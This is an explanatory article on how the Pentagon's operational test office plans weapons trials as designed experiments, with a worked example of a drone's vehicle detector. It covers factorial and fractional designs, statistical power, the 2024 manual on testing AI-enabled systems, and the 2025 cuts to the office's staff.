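# Design of experiments in military operational testing and its limits for learned systems

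## Operational tests, designed experiments and learned systems

An operational test is a trial of a military system by typical users, under conditions as close to combat as the testers can make them, before the armed forces buy the system in quantity or field it. U.S. statute defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether weapons and equipment are effective and suitable for use (U.S. Code, 2013). A system is effective if a unit can carry out its mission with it, and suitable, roughly, if the unit can keep it running with the maintenance and training that ordinary soldiers receive.

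In 1983 Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, or the operational test office) to oversee such tests. Two members of Congress, in a letter quoted by Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* in August 2026, recalled that it was created because M-16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York air-defence gun had failed in testing. The Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University's *Test and Evaluation Guide* (2016) explains that before a major programme goes into full production, the office must report to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether their results confirm that the item is effective, suitable and survivable in combat. A 2025 order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, though the number had risen to 45 by that September, and its oversight list fell from 265 programmes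 to 173 in a year, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

According to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), military testing had no standard method until recently. In 2010 the Pentagon's operational test office issued guidance on planning operational tests as designed experiments, in which testers deliberately vary a few battlefield conditions and estimate how each one changes performance. The method works well for systems whose performance depends on a few conditions that testers can name. It is less clear whether it works for a system that learned its behaviour from data.

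### Why live runs are few

In a developer's test, engineers check whether a product meets its specification. They choose the conditions, often hold them steady, and fix faults as they find them. Operational testers take the product as the troops will receive it. The DoD instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires articles representative of production, trained operators, and the threats and targets the system is likely to meet. The trial must run end to end, with every other system the weapon needs to work. The contractor's staff may take part only in the roles they will have once the system is in service. Testers may count data from earlier developer's tests if a formal scoring process shows they are adequate, but the initial operational test must cover whatever those data do not.

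The distinction matters for software that recognises objects. A developer may report that a neural network finds 92% of the vehicles in a set of stored photographs. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cautioned that technical measures of a module may not correlate directly with operational performance (CNAS, 2025). The operator may overlook a vehicle that the network has correctly marked on a crowded screen, or the video link may drop.

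Realistic tests are expensive, which limits the number of runs. *Design of Experiments*, the guidance to programmes from the operational test office (DOT&E), lists targets, weapons and specialised range facilities among the items that planners must reserve early because they take so long to obtain. Suppose a drone team can fly only eight useful passes a day because crews have to move the target vehicles and wait for the right light. Ten days on the range give 80 runs, and doubling the budget gives 160. In a missile test, each run also uses up a missile. Tests usually have tens of runs, or a few hundred, and the guidance calls for planners to state the statistical power and confidence of a design so that decision makers can weigh cost against certainty.

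### Factors, levels and cells

Suppose a small drone carries a colour camera and a neural network that marks armoured vehicles in the video for an operator on the ground. The testers suspect that four conditions matter, and they pick two settings for each.

| Factor | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| Range to the vehicle | 500 m | 1,500 m |
| Light | day | dusk |
| Background | open ground | woodland edge |
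| Camouflage net | absent | present |

Each row is a factor, a condition that the testers vary, and its settings are the levels. A cell combines one level from every row, such as a netted vehicle at a woodland edge, at dusk, 1,500 metres away. Four factors with two levels each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 cells, so 80 runs would put five in each. The response is the outcome that the testers record in every run, here whether the detector marks the vehicle before the drone has passed it. Testers also need runs over empty ground, because a detector that marked every object would score perfectly on this response. The operational envelope is the whole range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, and the 16 cells are points inside it. Here the envelope might cover any distance up to two kilometres, any hour from dawn to nightfall, and every kind of terrain where the army expects to fight.

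The terms come from industrial statistics. *Process Improvement*, a chapter of the engineering statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), starts from a black box with a few inputs that the experimenter can set and one or more outputs to measure. Other inputs, such as the weather or the operator on duty, are outside the experimenter's control. The handbook advises measuring those that have a significant effect and using them in the analysis. An effect is the change in the response when a factor moves from one level to another. An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

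### What changing one factor at a time misses

Many engineers learned to vary one factor at a time and hold the others constant. The invented detection rates below show how this approach goes wrong for two of the detector's factors.

| | No net | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 95% | 85% |
| Dusk | 90% | 40% |

A tester who varies one factor at a time measures a rate of 95% by day without a net, 90% at dusk without a net, and 85% by day with a net. Adding the five-point and ten-point losses, she expects 80% for a netted vehicle at dusk. The true rate is 40%, but her plan does not test that combination. The net lowers the rate by ten points by day and by fifty at dusk, and the forty-point difference is the interaction.

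The same thing in symbols, following the linear model in the NIST handbook:

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₁₂X₁X₂

Here Y is the detection rate in percentage points, X₁ is 1 at dusk and 0 by day, and X₂ is 1 with a net and 0 without. The values β₀ = 95, β₁ = −5, β₂ = −10 and β₁₂ = −40 reproduce the table. In each of the tester's three conditions at least one of the Xs is 0, so the product X₁X₂ is always 0 and her data contain no information about β₁₂, however many times she repeats the runs. To estimate β₁₂, she also needs runs in the fourth condition, at dusk with a net.

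In *Do Interactions Matter?*, the statistician George Box (1989) disputed colleagues' claims that interactions were unimportant in industry or that a change of scale would remove them. His main example was a bearing made by the Swedish company SKF. An engineer there tested three factors at two levels each: the heat treatment of the inner ring, the osculation of the outer ring (how closely its groove fits the balls) and the design of the cage. The cage made little difference, contrary to what people in the trade believed. Raising the other two factors together increased the bearing's life fivefold. Manufacturers had been making such bearings for decades, and Box thought they had probably missed this effect because most engineers changed only one factor at a time.

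Box chose that example because it is striking, so it does not show how often large interactions occur. The point about scale is also partly right, since two effects that fail to add up in percentages sometimes add up in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of hits to misses). The detector's effects do not add up on that scale either, because adding the separate effects of dusk and net predicts a rate of about 73% for the fourth cell, still far above 40%. A test team cannot know beforehand whether the effects will add up, which is the practical reason for running the fourth cell.

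The other argument for varying factors together is that it takes fewer runs. With ten runs in each of the four cells, the comparison of day with dusk uses all 40 runs, 20 on each side, and so does the comparison of net with no net. Varying one factor at a time would take 60 runs to put 20 on each side of both comparisons. For three factors, the chemical encyclopedia article *Design of Experiments* (2024) gives 16 runs when factors are varied one at a time and 8 when they are varied together. The same arithmetic gives 40 and 16 for the detector's four factors.

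The saving shrinks when interactions are large. In the table above, the detector loses an average of 25 points at dusk, but the loss is 5 points for vehicles without a net and 45 for vehicles with one. Testers who find such a pattern have to read each cell separately, and each cell's estimate then rests on only ten runs.

### Perception models and decision models

The statistical method described so far needs a short list of conditions that testers can set and a response that a fairly simple formula can approximate. It does not depend on what is inside the system under test. Artillery suits the method because the physics of flight links miss distance to range, wind and charge smoothly, and engineers understood that relationship long before the test.

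A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to data. In its manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoD (2024) contrasts such systems with conventional ones, whose decision logic programmers write by hand. According to the manual, AI models commonly depend heavily on operating conditions, in ways that are difficult to anticipate. The manual's definition of AI ranges from perceiving an environment to formulating options for action, and a different kind of model corresponds to each end of that range.

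A perception model turns sensor data into detections or labels. The drone's vehicle detector, for example, takes an image and outputs boxes with confidence scores. A decision model takes a situation and chooses an action or a recommendation. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, describes two examples. On a training flight in 2020, an algorithm controlled the sensors and navigation systems of a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft while the pilot flew the plane. In the AlphaDogfight contest, a program trained by deep reinforcement learning (trial and error, guided by a score) beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated combat. DoD's 2024 manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI from its scope until test procedures for them mature.

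The National Academies committee concluded that existing test processes "do not translate directly" to AI. It made this judgement early, when there was little operational testing of modern AI systems to learn from. Its interviews suggested that the Air Force had not yet bought any modern AI capability through its standard process for major programmes, except possibly in classified work. USD(R&E)'s *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from the Pentagon office that oversees developers' tests, also acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

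### An image as an input

The size of the input is one reason. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 640 × 640 × 3 = 1,228,800 numbers in total. If each can take 256 values, the number of possible images has nearly three million digits. Each image is a point in a space of 1,228,800 dimensions, called the input space, and the detector assigns an output to every point in it.

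Most of those points are coloured noise that no camera will ever record, so the raw count exaggerates the difficulty. The images a drone could really take occupy a tiny part of the space, but nobody has a list of coordinates for that part. Range, light, background and net are only four factors, while the pixels also depend on the vehicle's type and orientation, mud on the hull, tree shadows, motion blur and video compression. Older weapons such as heat-seeking missiles also receive far more than four numbers. But where engineers wrote the rule themselves, such as a threshold on the size and brightness of a hot spot, they know which properties of the scene it uses and can choose factors to match. They have no such list of properties for a trained network.

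Two runs in the same cell can therefore differ in ways that decide the outcome. Within-cell variation is the difference in outcome between inputs that share the same level of every listed factor. Suppose the detector finds the vehicle in all five runs of one cell. A detector that finds only 55% of such vehicles would do the same about one time in twenty, even if the five runs were a random draw from everything that fits the cell's description. The runs are seldom a random draw, because the same two or three tanks, parked on the same range in the same month, usually stand in for every vehicle the cell is supposed to represent.

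Video does not solve the problem. A twenty-second pass at thirty frames a second yields 600 images, and 80 passes yield 48,000, but consecutive frames show the same tank under the same tree, so testers learn very little from them about other tanks.

DoD's manual on AI-enabled systems requires an independent test dataset that shares no items with the development data, that developers never receive, and that includes examples unlike the training data. Such a dataset guards against a model that has memorised its training examples, but it does not show how far results on any finite dataset extend to images from an actual campaign.

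The testers could enlarge the matrix. Five ranges, five light conditions, four backgrounds and a net or no net make 200 cells, which would take 200 live runs at one run each. Whether the testers can predict from 16 cells, or from 200, how the detector will do on images nobody has seen depends on how much the outcome varies within a cell and on whether the runs in each cell resemble what the drone will meet there in use.

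## How the operational test office made designed experiments the norm

Statisticians criticised the Pentagon's operational tests well before the test office changed its rules. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) judged that the Pentagon's use of operational testing in weapons development "is not coherent". The panel behind the report, which looked mainly at the largest programmes, found that defence practice differed substantially from best practice and that operational tests were worse as a result. It noted that industry also has to assess products for many environments, and that eighty years of work on experimental design had greatly improved on "direct but naive" ways of planning such tests.

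Each service has its own operational test agency, which plans and runs the trials that the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, oversees. In February 2009 DOT&E brought together the agencies' technical staff and two experimental design experts from NIST. In the agreement that followed, DOT&E's *Using Design of Experiments for Operational Test and Evaluation*, the agencies' commanders endorsed designed experiments as worth serious consideration in every test programme. Early in a programme, subject-matter experts would identify the conditions likely to drive performance. Contractors, developmental testers and operational testers would plan together. Early tests, even of single components, would shape later ones, so that the initial operational test mostly confirmed what the team already knew. The agencies also cautioned that they would need trained staff and that designed experiments would not necessarily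 make testing cheaper.

### The 2010 memorandum

The agreement left each agency free to decide how far to go. J. Michael Gilmore, the office's director, tightened this on 19 October 2010 in DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments (DOE) in Operational Test* (2010), where he told the agencies what he would look for before he approved a test plan:

- a goal for the experiment that reflects how well a unit completes its whole mission in a realistic environment;
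- numerical responses that measure the mission, for both effectiveness and suitability;
- the factors that affect those responses, with a plan that covers their levels systematically and concentrates on the most important;
- a method for varying the factors across developers' tests as well as operational ones;
- the statistical power and confidence of the design, so that decision makers can judge "how much testing is enough".

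Gilmore said he wanted substance and not a "cookbook", because each programme would need its own compromises. He left operators and engineers to choose the questions, factors and levels at the start of planning. That works if the experts know what matters, which is hard to know for a trained network.

### What Gilmore found wrong in the Navy's tests

By 2013 all the agencies had adopted designed experiments to some degree. In DOT&E's *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation* (2013), Gilmore told the Navy's test agency that it was not complying with the intent of his guidance. The Navy's testers planned most trials to check whether a system met the figure in its requirements document. Gilmore wanted them to measure how performance changed across the operational envelope, and he treated checking the requirement as one part of that job.

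The drone's invented detection rates average 77.5% across the four cells. If the requirement is 75%, a test planned only to compare that average with the requirement would tend to pass a detector that misses three out of five netted vehicles at dusk. Gilmore gave the example of a system that always fails in one condition and always succeeds in another, for which an average of 50% means nothing.

He therefore told the Navy to stop basing test size on a single comparison of an overall average with a threshold. He said planners should normally calculate the power to detect each factor's effect and justify the size of effect they expect. He allowed exceptions where testers cannot vary any factor, or where a product such as body armour must meet its threshold. In those cases he asked for curves showing the risk of a wrong conclusion at several test sizes.

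Gilmore also objected to designs that changed two factors together. In trials of the Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System, a guided rocket, the testers flew all the low-altitude runs at short slant range (the straight-line distance to the target) and the high-altitude runs at long slant range. Let X₁ be 1 at high altitude and 0 at low, and X₂ be 1 at long range and 0 at short. In every run X₁ and X₂ were equal, so a linear model with an interaction shrinks to

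Y = β₀ + (β₁ + β₂ + β₁₂)X

where X is the common value. The testers could estimate the sum in brackets but not its parts, however many rockets they fired. They could not tell whether altitude or range caused the difference in performance, and they had no basis for predicting what would happen at low altitude and long range.

Other designs left out conditions that sailors would meet. The draft plan for the Evolved Sea Sparrow Missile, which defends ships, concentrated on single incoming missiles because the requirement covered only those, although the Navy uses it against raids of two or more. In the plan for the LHA-6 amphibious ship, testers would only record the angle at which a threat arrived. That angle could change the result because the ship's guns are not arranged symmetrically, and the testers could have set it because they were steering the targets by remote control. Gilmore's rule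 was to control an important factor wherever possible, because some of its levels may never occur if testers only record it.

He also wanted testers to measure a continuous response instead of hits and misses wherever they could find one. For the drone, they might use the distance at which the detector first marks a vehicle. A month later he issued a memorandum on the statistics of judging a design.

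Gilmore gave the Navy 60 days to report how it would improve, and suggested that it train its staff and hire government experts in experimental design. His complaints suggest that after three years the method's terms were in wider use than its statistics. He did praise several Navy programmes for their good continuous measures, and named two designs that avoided the single overall comparison.

### Cost, realism and free play

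The Navy testers' manual for test directors warned that unnecessary conditions "can exponentially grow the size of the test". This is true if testers run every combination, since seven factors with two levels each already make 128 combinations. DOT&E replied that other designs spread a fixed number of runs over more conditions without repeating each one. Gilmore added that dropping a condition saves few runs, because runs in one condition also help estimate the random variation in the others. If the testers of the P-8A patrol aircraft gave up one environment, he expected them to keep the same total number of runs.

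That reply depends on the runs behaving alike enough for a model to pool them, which Gilmore himself said was true for many designs but not all. The assumption is fair for miss distance but riskier for a detector that might fail on one pattern of shadow and work on the next.

Testers also face conditions they cannot set, such as the state of the sea. Gilmore accepted that physical limits and test ranges sometimes force a poor design. In such cases he asked testers to calculate how much statistical power they lost and to include the recorded values of those conditions in their analysis. If a threat was unavailable, they were to work with his office to find a way round the problem instead of leaving the threat out. He also argued that repeated runs in the one specified condition were a poor guide to combat, because the fleet would use its equipment against threats and in places that the requirements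 never mentioned.

Free play, in which the opposing force chooses its own tactics instead of following a script, is harder to reconcile with the method, and neither memorandum addresses it. If an opposing commander covers his vehicles with nets every evening and uncovers them every morning, his behavior is realistic, but it confounds light and nets just as the rocket trials confounded altitude and range. Recording his choices does not help, because no analysis can separate the effects of two factors that always change together.

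A test team could compromise by fixing the light and terrain for each run and letting the opponent decide everything else. The team could still make its planned comparisons, but the opponent's decisions would add variation within each cell. The team would then need more runs per cell to detect differences between cells, which brings back the cost problem.

### The 2024 manual on AI-enabled systems

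The office's manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoDM 5000.101, took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers both live-fire and operational testing. It applies to systems bought through any DoD acquisition pathway, including special access programmes, and to missile defence. It covers machine learning, neural networks and other adaptive algorithms, but focuses on supervised learning, in which developers fit a model to examples labelled with the right answers. The office considered test procedures most mature in that area. The manual clearly covers the drone's vehicle detector.

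The manual excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI", though the office has promised to revisit the exclusion. The manual therefore does not cover programs that learn tactics by trial and error, or language models that might draft plans for a commander. The exclusion is not entirely consistent, because the manual's instructions to testers include planning for hallucinations, which its glossary defines as a fault of generated content. Other law and policy still require operational testing of excluded systems, but their testers have no AI-specific procedures to follow.

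For the systems it does cover, the manual separates four kinds of dataset. Developers fit the model to a training set and tune its settings on a validation set from the same population. Developers and testers share a test set so that both measure the finished model in the same way. Only the testers hold the fourth, the independent test set, which must draw on existing military scenarios, represent operational conditions and allow for erroneous inputs. The programme manager and the test organisations appoint a trusted agent to help build and maintain the test data, and the independent set should grow over time. Its value still depends on how well its authors foresee a campaign, much as the value of a test matrix depends on the experts who choose its factors.

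The manual's aim is close to Gilmore's, since it requires testers to define the operational space and justify their conclusions about performance across all of it. Its example methods are different, and include differential testing (comparing similar programs and treating disagreement as a sign of a fault), fuzz testing (feeding in random and unexpected inputs) and combinatorial testing, though it refers testers to the office's general instruction for the ordinary rules of planning. Testers must also set criteria for an adequate dataset, which may include synthetic data.

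DoDM 5000.101 is still in force. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list under the Pentagon's new name, includes changes to other documents as late as July 2026 but lists the manual with its original date and no amendment. In DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which runs to April 2026, the latest entry on operational testing is the general instruction issued the same day as the manual in 2024. Neither source lists the promised extension to reinforcement learning and generative AI.

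### Who is left to review the designs

Gilmore's rules worked through approval, so somebody in the office had to read each plan and judge its factors and power calculations. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shed work that he considered redundant or nonessential, and projected savings of $300 million a year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the authorised civilian posts by area:

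| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The columns for June 2025 and January 2026 add up to 30 and 45 posts. The May 2025 column includes only 89 of the 126 posts that GAO reports for the whole office. Cyber and space have recovered most of their posts, while land warfare has about a quarter of its posts. The office also closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times.

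The oversight list held between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell to 173 in 2025. Some programmes left because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. Even so, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two before the staff cuts to almost four, with 45 posts for 173 programmes. Action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had received more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know. They thought this raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO did not confirm any case of this.

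Many fast-moving projects are outside the office's oversight. In February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of about 110 efforts in the middle tier of acquisition, a pathway for fielding equipment quickly. The AI manual also applies to programmes that are not on the list, but the services can interpret it for themselves in those programmes because the director's power to approve departures from it covers only listed systems.

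The order also ended the office's contractor support, which came mainly from IDA, a nonprofit research centre that supplied technical analysis. IDA's president told staff in June 2025 that the Pentagon had terminated all IDA's tasks for the office, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. Action officers also lost access for about two months to the raw test data, which IDA managed. Some of the relationship appears to have resumed, since GAO still described IDA in June 2026 as a provider of contracted analysis to the office. GAO also asked whether the Pentagon should build its own data repository.

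Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its work, including contracts with such research centres. In an August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argued that the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted 25 years of unclassified annual reports to readers with a military identity card, according to a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That concern is plausible, but the law requires an unclassified annual report that needs no controls on its distribution, and Military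 Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) noted a legal duty to publish it online. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found on 17 August that anyone with the direct address could still reach the files on the Pentagon's website, and it has since posted its own copies.

The House's defence bill for fiscal 2027 contains a section on the office's deputy directors, according to the tracking site Bill Sponsor. Hegseth's reorganisation had abolished those posts at senior executive rank. The leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating the final act in late November 2026, Defense Daily reported.

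## From a test matrix to a model of performance

### Choosing what to measure and what to vary

A team that plans a test as Gilmore asked states its goal, chooses a response, lists the factors and levels, picks a design, flies the runs, fits a model and reports performance from that model. Most of the mathematics is in the later steps. In DOT&E's *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013), Gilmore explained how he judged designs, starting with the responses, factors, levels and form of model, although these are hard to score.

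The choice of response variable largely determines how many runs a test needs. DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013) include a notional test of a handheld detector for chemical agents, with four factors at two levels each. To notice a ten-percentage-point change in the probability of detection, at 90% confidence and 80% power, testers would need 224 trials if they recorded only whether the alarm sounded in time, but 80 if they recorded how long it took to sound.

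If the drone's testers record the distance at first detection, some passes will give no distance because the detector never marks the vehicle. Analysts still use these passes but treat them as censored, since they know only that the distance would have been shorter than the closest approach. They then fit one distribution to the exact and censored values together. In an example with ten aircraft searches, three of which ended without a detection, DOT&E reported that this technique narrowed the interval for the detection probability by 16% compared with counting successes. Requirements often state a detection rate, though, so the drone team also has to plan for the harder case of hits and misses.

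Next, the testers sort the conditions that might matter into those they will vary to a plan, those they will hold constant and those they will record as they occur. The Air Force's operational test centre sorts them by how much each condition is likely to change performance and how often each of its levels occurs in operations. If a condition matters and all its levels are common, the centre varies it fully. It gives rare levels only a few demonstration flights. This saves runs but leaves little data on rare conditions, which may also be the ones that appeared least often in a learned detector's training data.

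### The second-order model

Testers should choose the form of the model before the design, because the design has to supply the data that the model needs. The usual choice is the second-order model:

y = β₀ + Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σᵢ βᵢᵢxᵢ² + ε

Here y is the response, each x is a factor, and ε is the variation from run to run that the factors do not explain. The first sum contains the main effects, the second the interactions between pairs of factors, and the third the squared terms, which allow for curvature in the response. Analysts usually rescale each factor so that its lowest level is −1 and its highest is +1. If the test covers ranges from 500 to 1,500 metres, 500 metres becomes −1, 1,000 metres becomes 0 and 1,500 metres becomes +1.

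For the drone's detector, let x₁ be range, x₂ light, x₃ background and x₄ the camouflage net. With two levels each, x² is always 1, so the squared terms merge into β₀ and the model has eleven coefficients:

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄ + β₁₂x₁x₂ + β₁₃x₁x₃ + β₁₄x₁x₄ + β₂₃x₂x₃ + β₂₄x₂x₄ + β₃₄x₃x₄ + ε

On the −1 to +1 scale, the invented detection rates for light and net give β₀ = 77.5, β₂ = −12.5, β₄ = −15 and β₂₄ = −10. If range and background make no difference, the other coefficients are zero. Moving from day to dusk changes x₂ by two units, so the detection rate is on average 25 points lower at dusk.

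### How small an effect 160 runs can detect

Suppose the team can afford 160 passes over a vehicle, ten in each of the 16 cells, and the detector finds about 80% of the vehicles. To estimate the effect of dusk, the testers compare the 80 passes by day with the 80 at dusk. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in that comparison, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 × (1/80 + 1/80)) ≈ 0.063

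or 6.3 percentage points. The design is balanced, so the figure is the same for range, background and net.

The testers must then choose how much risk to accept. Confidence is the probability that they report no effect when there is none, and power is the probability that they detect an effect of a stated size when it exists. With 80% power, the smallest difference they can detect is (z + 0.84) × 0.063, where z is 1.28 for 80% confidence and 1.96 for 95%. This is about 13 points at 80% confidence and 18 points at 95%, rising to 19 and 25 with only 80 runs.

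These are large differences for a weapon. If the detector really loses ten points at dusk, the 160-run test would miss the loss about four times in ten at 80% confidence, and about two times in three at 95%. Interactions are even harder to detect. The standard error for whether a net reduces detection more at dusk than by day is twice as large, so the smallest detectable gap is 27 points at 80% confidence and 35 at 95%. The test could detect the invented gap of 40 points, but probably not a gap of 20.

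Most of the plans in the appendices use 80% confidence. Gilmore was concerned about missed faults, and wrote that if a test is too weak to find a system's flaws, "we have failed in our duty as testers". But 80% confidence produces more false alarms than a higher level would. The detector's model has four main effects and six interactions to check. If none of the ten were real, a test at 80% confidence would still flag two on average, and would flag at least one about 89% of the time. An effect that appears only at 80% confidence is therefore a better reason to fly more tests than to change tactics.

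Planners also have to state the size of effect in plain units, such as points or metres lost, because a signal-to-noise ratio (the size of the effect divided by the run-to-run spread) is easier to misread. In a DOT&E tutorial on a ten-run missile test, two commercial programs gave 41% and 77% power for the same coefficient at the same nominal ratio because they made different assumptions.

### Flying half of the cells

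If the team doesn't have time to set up all 16 cells, it can use a fractional factorial design, which tests only a chosen part of them. The half below includes every cell with an even number of factors at their second level.

| Range | Light | Background | Net | x₁x₃ | x₂x₄ | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | day | open | absent | + | + | 95% |
| 1,500 m | day | open | present | − | − | 85% |
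| 500 m | dusk | open | present | + | + | 40% |
| 1,500 m | dusk | open | absent | − | − | 90% |
| 500 m | day | woodland | present | − | − | 85% |
| 1,500 m | day | woodland | absent | + | + | 95% |
| 500 m | dusk | woodland | absent | − | − | 90% |
| 1,500 m | dusk | woodland | present | + | + | 40% |

Each factor is still at each level in four of the eight cells, so the testers can estimate all four main effects. The trouble is in the two columns of signs, which are identical. The rows marked plus average 67.5% and the rows marked minus average 87.5%, a difference of 20 points. In truth it comes from light and net acting together, but the data would look the same if it came from range and background. Statisticians call such effects aliases. In this design there are three pairs of them:

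- range with light, and background with net;
- range with background, and light with net;
- range with net, and light with background.

A design's resolution describes how severe its aliasing is. In a Resolution III design, main effects may be indistinguishable from interactions between two factors. The eight cells above form a Resolution IV design, which separates main effects from those interactions but aliases some of the interactions with one another. A Resolution V design separates all main effects and two-factor interactions from one another.

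Halving the number of cells does not by itself make the main effects less precise. Their standard error depends on the total number of runs, so with 20 passes in each of eight cells it is still 6.3 points, and the team saves setup time. The team could also fly 80 passes in this half first and fly the other eight cells only if a suspicious 20-point effect appears. All 16 cells together separate the three pairs. Any change in weather or crew between the two halves would then mix only with the interaction of all four factors, which testers usually assume is negligible.

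### Curves, gaps and optimal designs

Testing a factor at two levels can show only a straight-line effect. If the detector works well out to 1,000 metres and then fails quickly, runs at 500 and 1,500 metres will not show where the drop begins. Response-surface designs add levels in between so that testers can estimate the squared terms. The common central composite design uses the corners of the factorial, a centre point and extra points along each axis. With range and measured light level as continuous factors, it needs nine points for each combination of background and net. In tests of new software for the F-15 fighter, the Air Force used a design of this kind to check the missile firing zones that the system gave pilots. The design crossed three numerical factors, such as the target's range and altitude, with two types of missile and two radar modes, and needed 64 of the 108 possible combinations.

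These standard designs assume that every combination is possible and that the team can afford the prescribed number of runs. When that is not so, software can search the allowed combinations for the set of runs that scores best on a mathematical criterion. Let X be a table with one row for each run and one column for each coefficient in the model, and let σ² be the variance from run to run. The variance of the fitted coefficients is σ²(X′X)⁻¹. For a condition whose own row of values is x, the variance of the model's prediction is

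σ² x′(X′X)⁻¹x

Neither formula depends on test results, so planners can compare designs before they book a range. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of X′X, which makes the coefficient estimates as precise as possible overall. An I-optimal design minimises the average prediction variance across the envelope, and a G-optimal design minimises the maximum. D-optimality suits a team that wants to know which factors matter, while I-optimality suits one that wants to estimate performance across the envelope.

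For the 160 runs over 16 cells, the prediction variance in each cell is σ² × 11/160. With σ at 0.4, the standard error of a predicted detection rate is about 10.5 percentage points, compared with 12.6 points from the ten runs in that cell alone. Using data from the other cells improves precision only modestly. In DOT&E's memorandum, Gilmore recommended plotting the prediction variance over the whole envelope, because a design can predict well in the middle and badly at the edges.

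The choice of test conditions can matter as much as the number of runs. The Army's Mobile Gun System, an armoured vehicle with a large gun, had only 16 test missions because the Army deployed it early. The missions varied in type, terrain, threat and light. At 80% confidence, the power to detect the effects of these factors ranged from zero to 53%. DOT&E calculated that a D-optimal choice of 16 missions would have raised the range to 37–72%.

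Collinearity is a milder form of aliasing, in which two factors tend to change together. Suppose air traffic rules push 80% of the dusk passes out to 1,500 metres and 80% of the day passes in to 500 metres, so that the correlation between range and light is 0.6. When only two factors are correlated, the variance inflation factor is 1/(1 − r²), or about 1.56 here, which raises the standard error of each effect by a quarter to about 7.9 points. Gilmore's memorandum gives 1 as the ideal variance inflation factor and advises staying below 5. That limit is generous, since a factor of 5 more than doubles the standard error, and a design could meet it while losing most of its power.

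### Running the test and fitting the model

Standard designs assume that testers do the runs in random order. If a crew takes all the short-range shots first and the long-range shots last, it improves with practice, which makes long range look easier than it is. The drone team can choose at random which runs use the net, but dusk comes only once a day, and moving the vehicles from open ground to woodland may take a morning. Testers handle factors like light and terrain with blocks, which group runs made under the same conditions, or with split-plot designs, which allow for factors that change only between groups.

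Both reduce statistical power. In a test of an aircraft jammer, crews could change the jamming mode during a flight but could change the type of aircraft only between flights, and they had eight flights. The plan had 98% power to detect a jamming effect as large as the run-to-run spread, but only 26% power to detect an aircraft effect of the same size.

The drone's 6.3-point standard error also depends on the 160 passes being independent. Suppose the team flies eight passes a day against a single background, and haze or crew fatigue gives passes on the same day a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the estimated background effect rises by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, and the smallest detectable difference at 95% confidence rises from 18 points to 23.

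After the runs, analysts fit the model by regression. In a DOT&E tutorial, twelve runs measure detection range for slow and fast targets, with and without countermeasures, three runs in each cell. The fitted model reproduces the four cell averages exactly, but analysts estimate the run-to-run spread from all twelve runs instead of three at a time, which shrinks the intervals by 25% to 50%. That gain depends on the spread being about the same in every cell.

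Hits and misses do not satisfy that condition, because their spread depends on the rate itself. An ordinary straight-line model can also give impossible answers. Fitted to the invented rates without the interaction term, it predicts that the detector finds 105% of vehicles by day without a net, and 50% at dusk with one. Analysts therefore use logistic regression, which models the log-odds. With X₁ as 1 at dusk and X₂ as 1 with a net, and 0 otherwise, the fitted equation is

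ln[p/(1 − p)] = 2.94 − 0.75X₁ − 1.21X₂ − 1.39X₁X₂

and its predictions always lie between 0 and 100%.

The report should then give a rate and an interval for each condition. If the 160 passes came out exactly at the invented rates, and range and background had no effect, the main table would be:

| Condition | Vehicles found | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, no net | 38 of 40 | 95% | 83–99% |
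| Dusk, no net | 36 of 40 | 90% | 77–96% |
| Day, net | 34 of 40 | 85% | 71–93% |
| Dusk, net | 16 of 40 | 40% | 26–55% |

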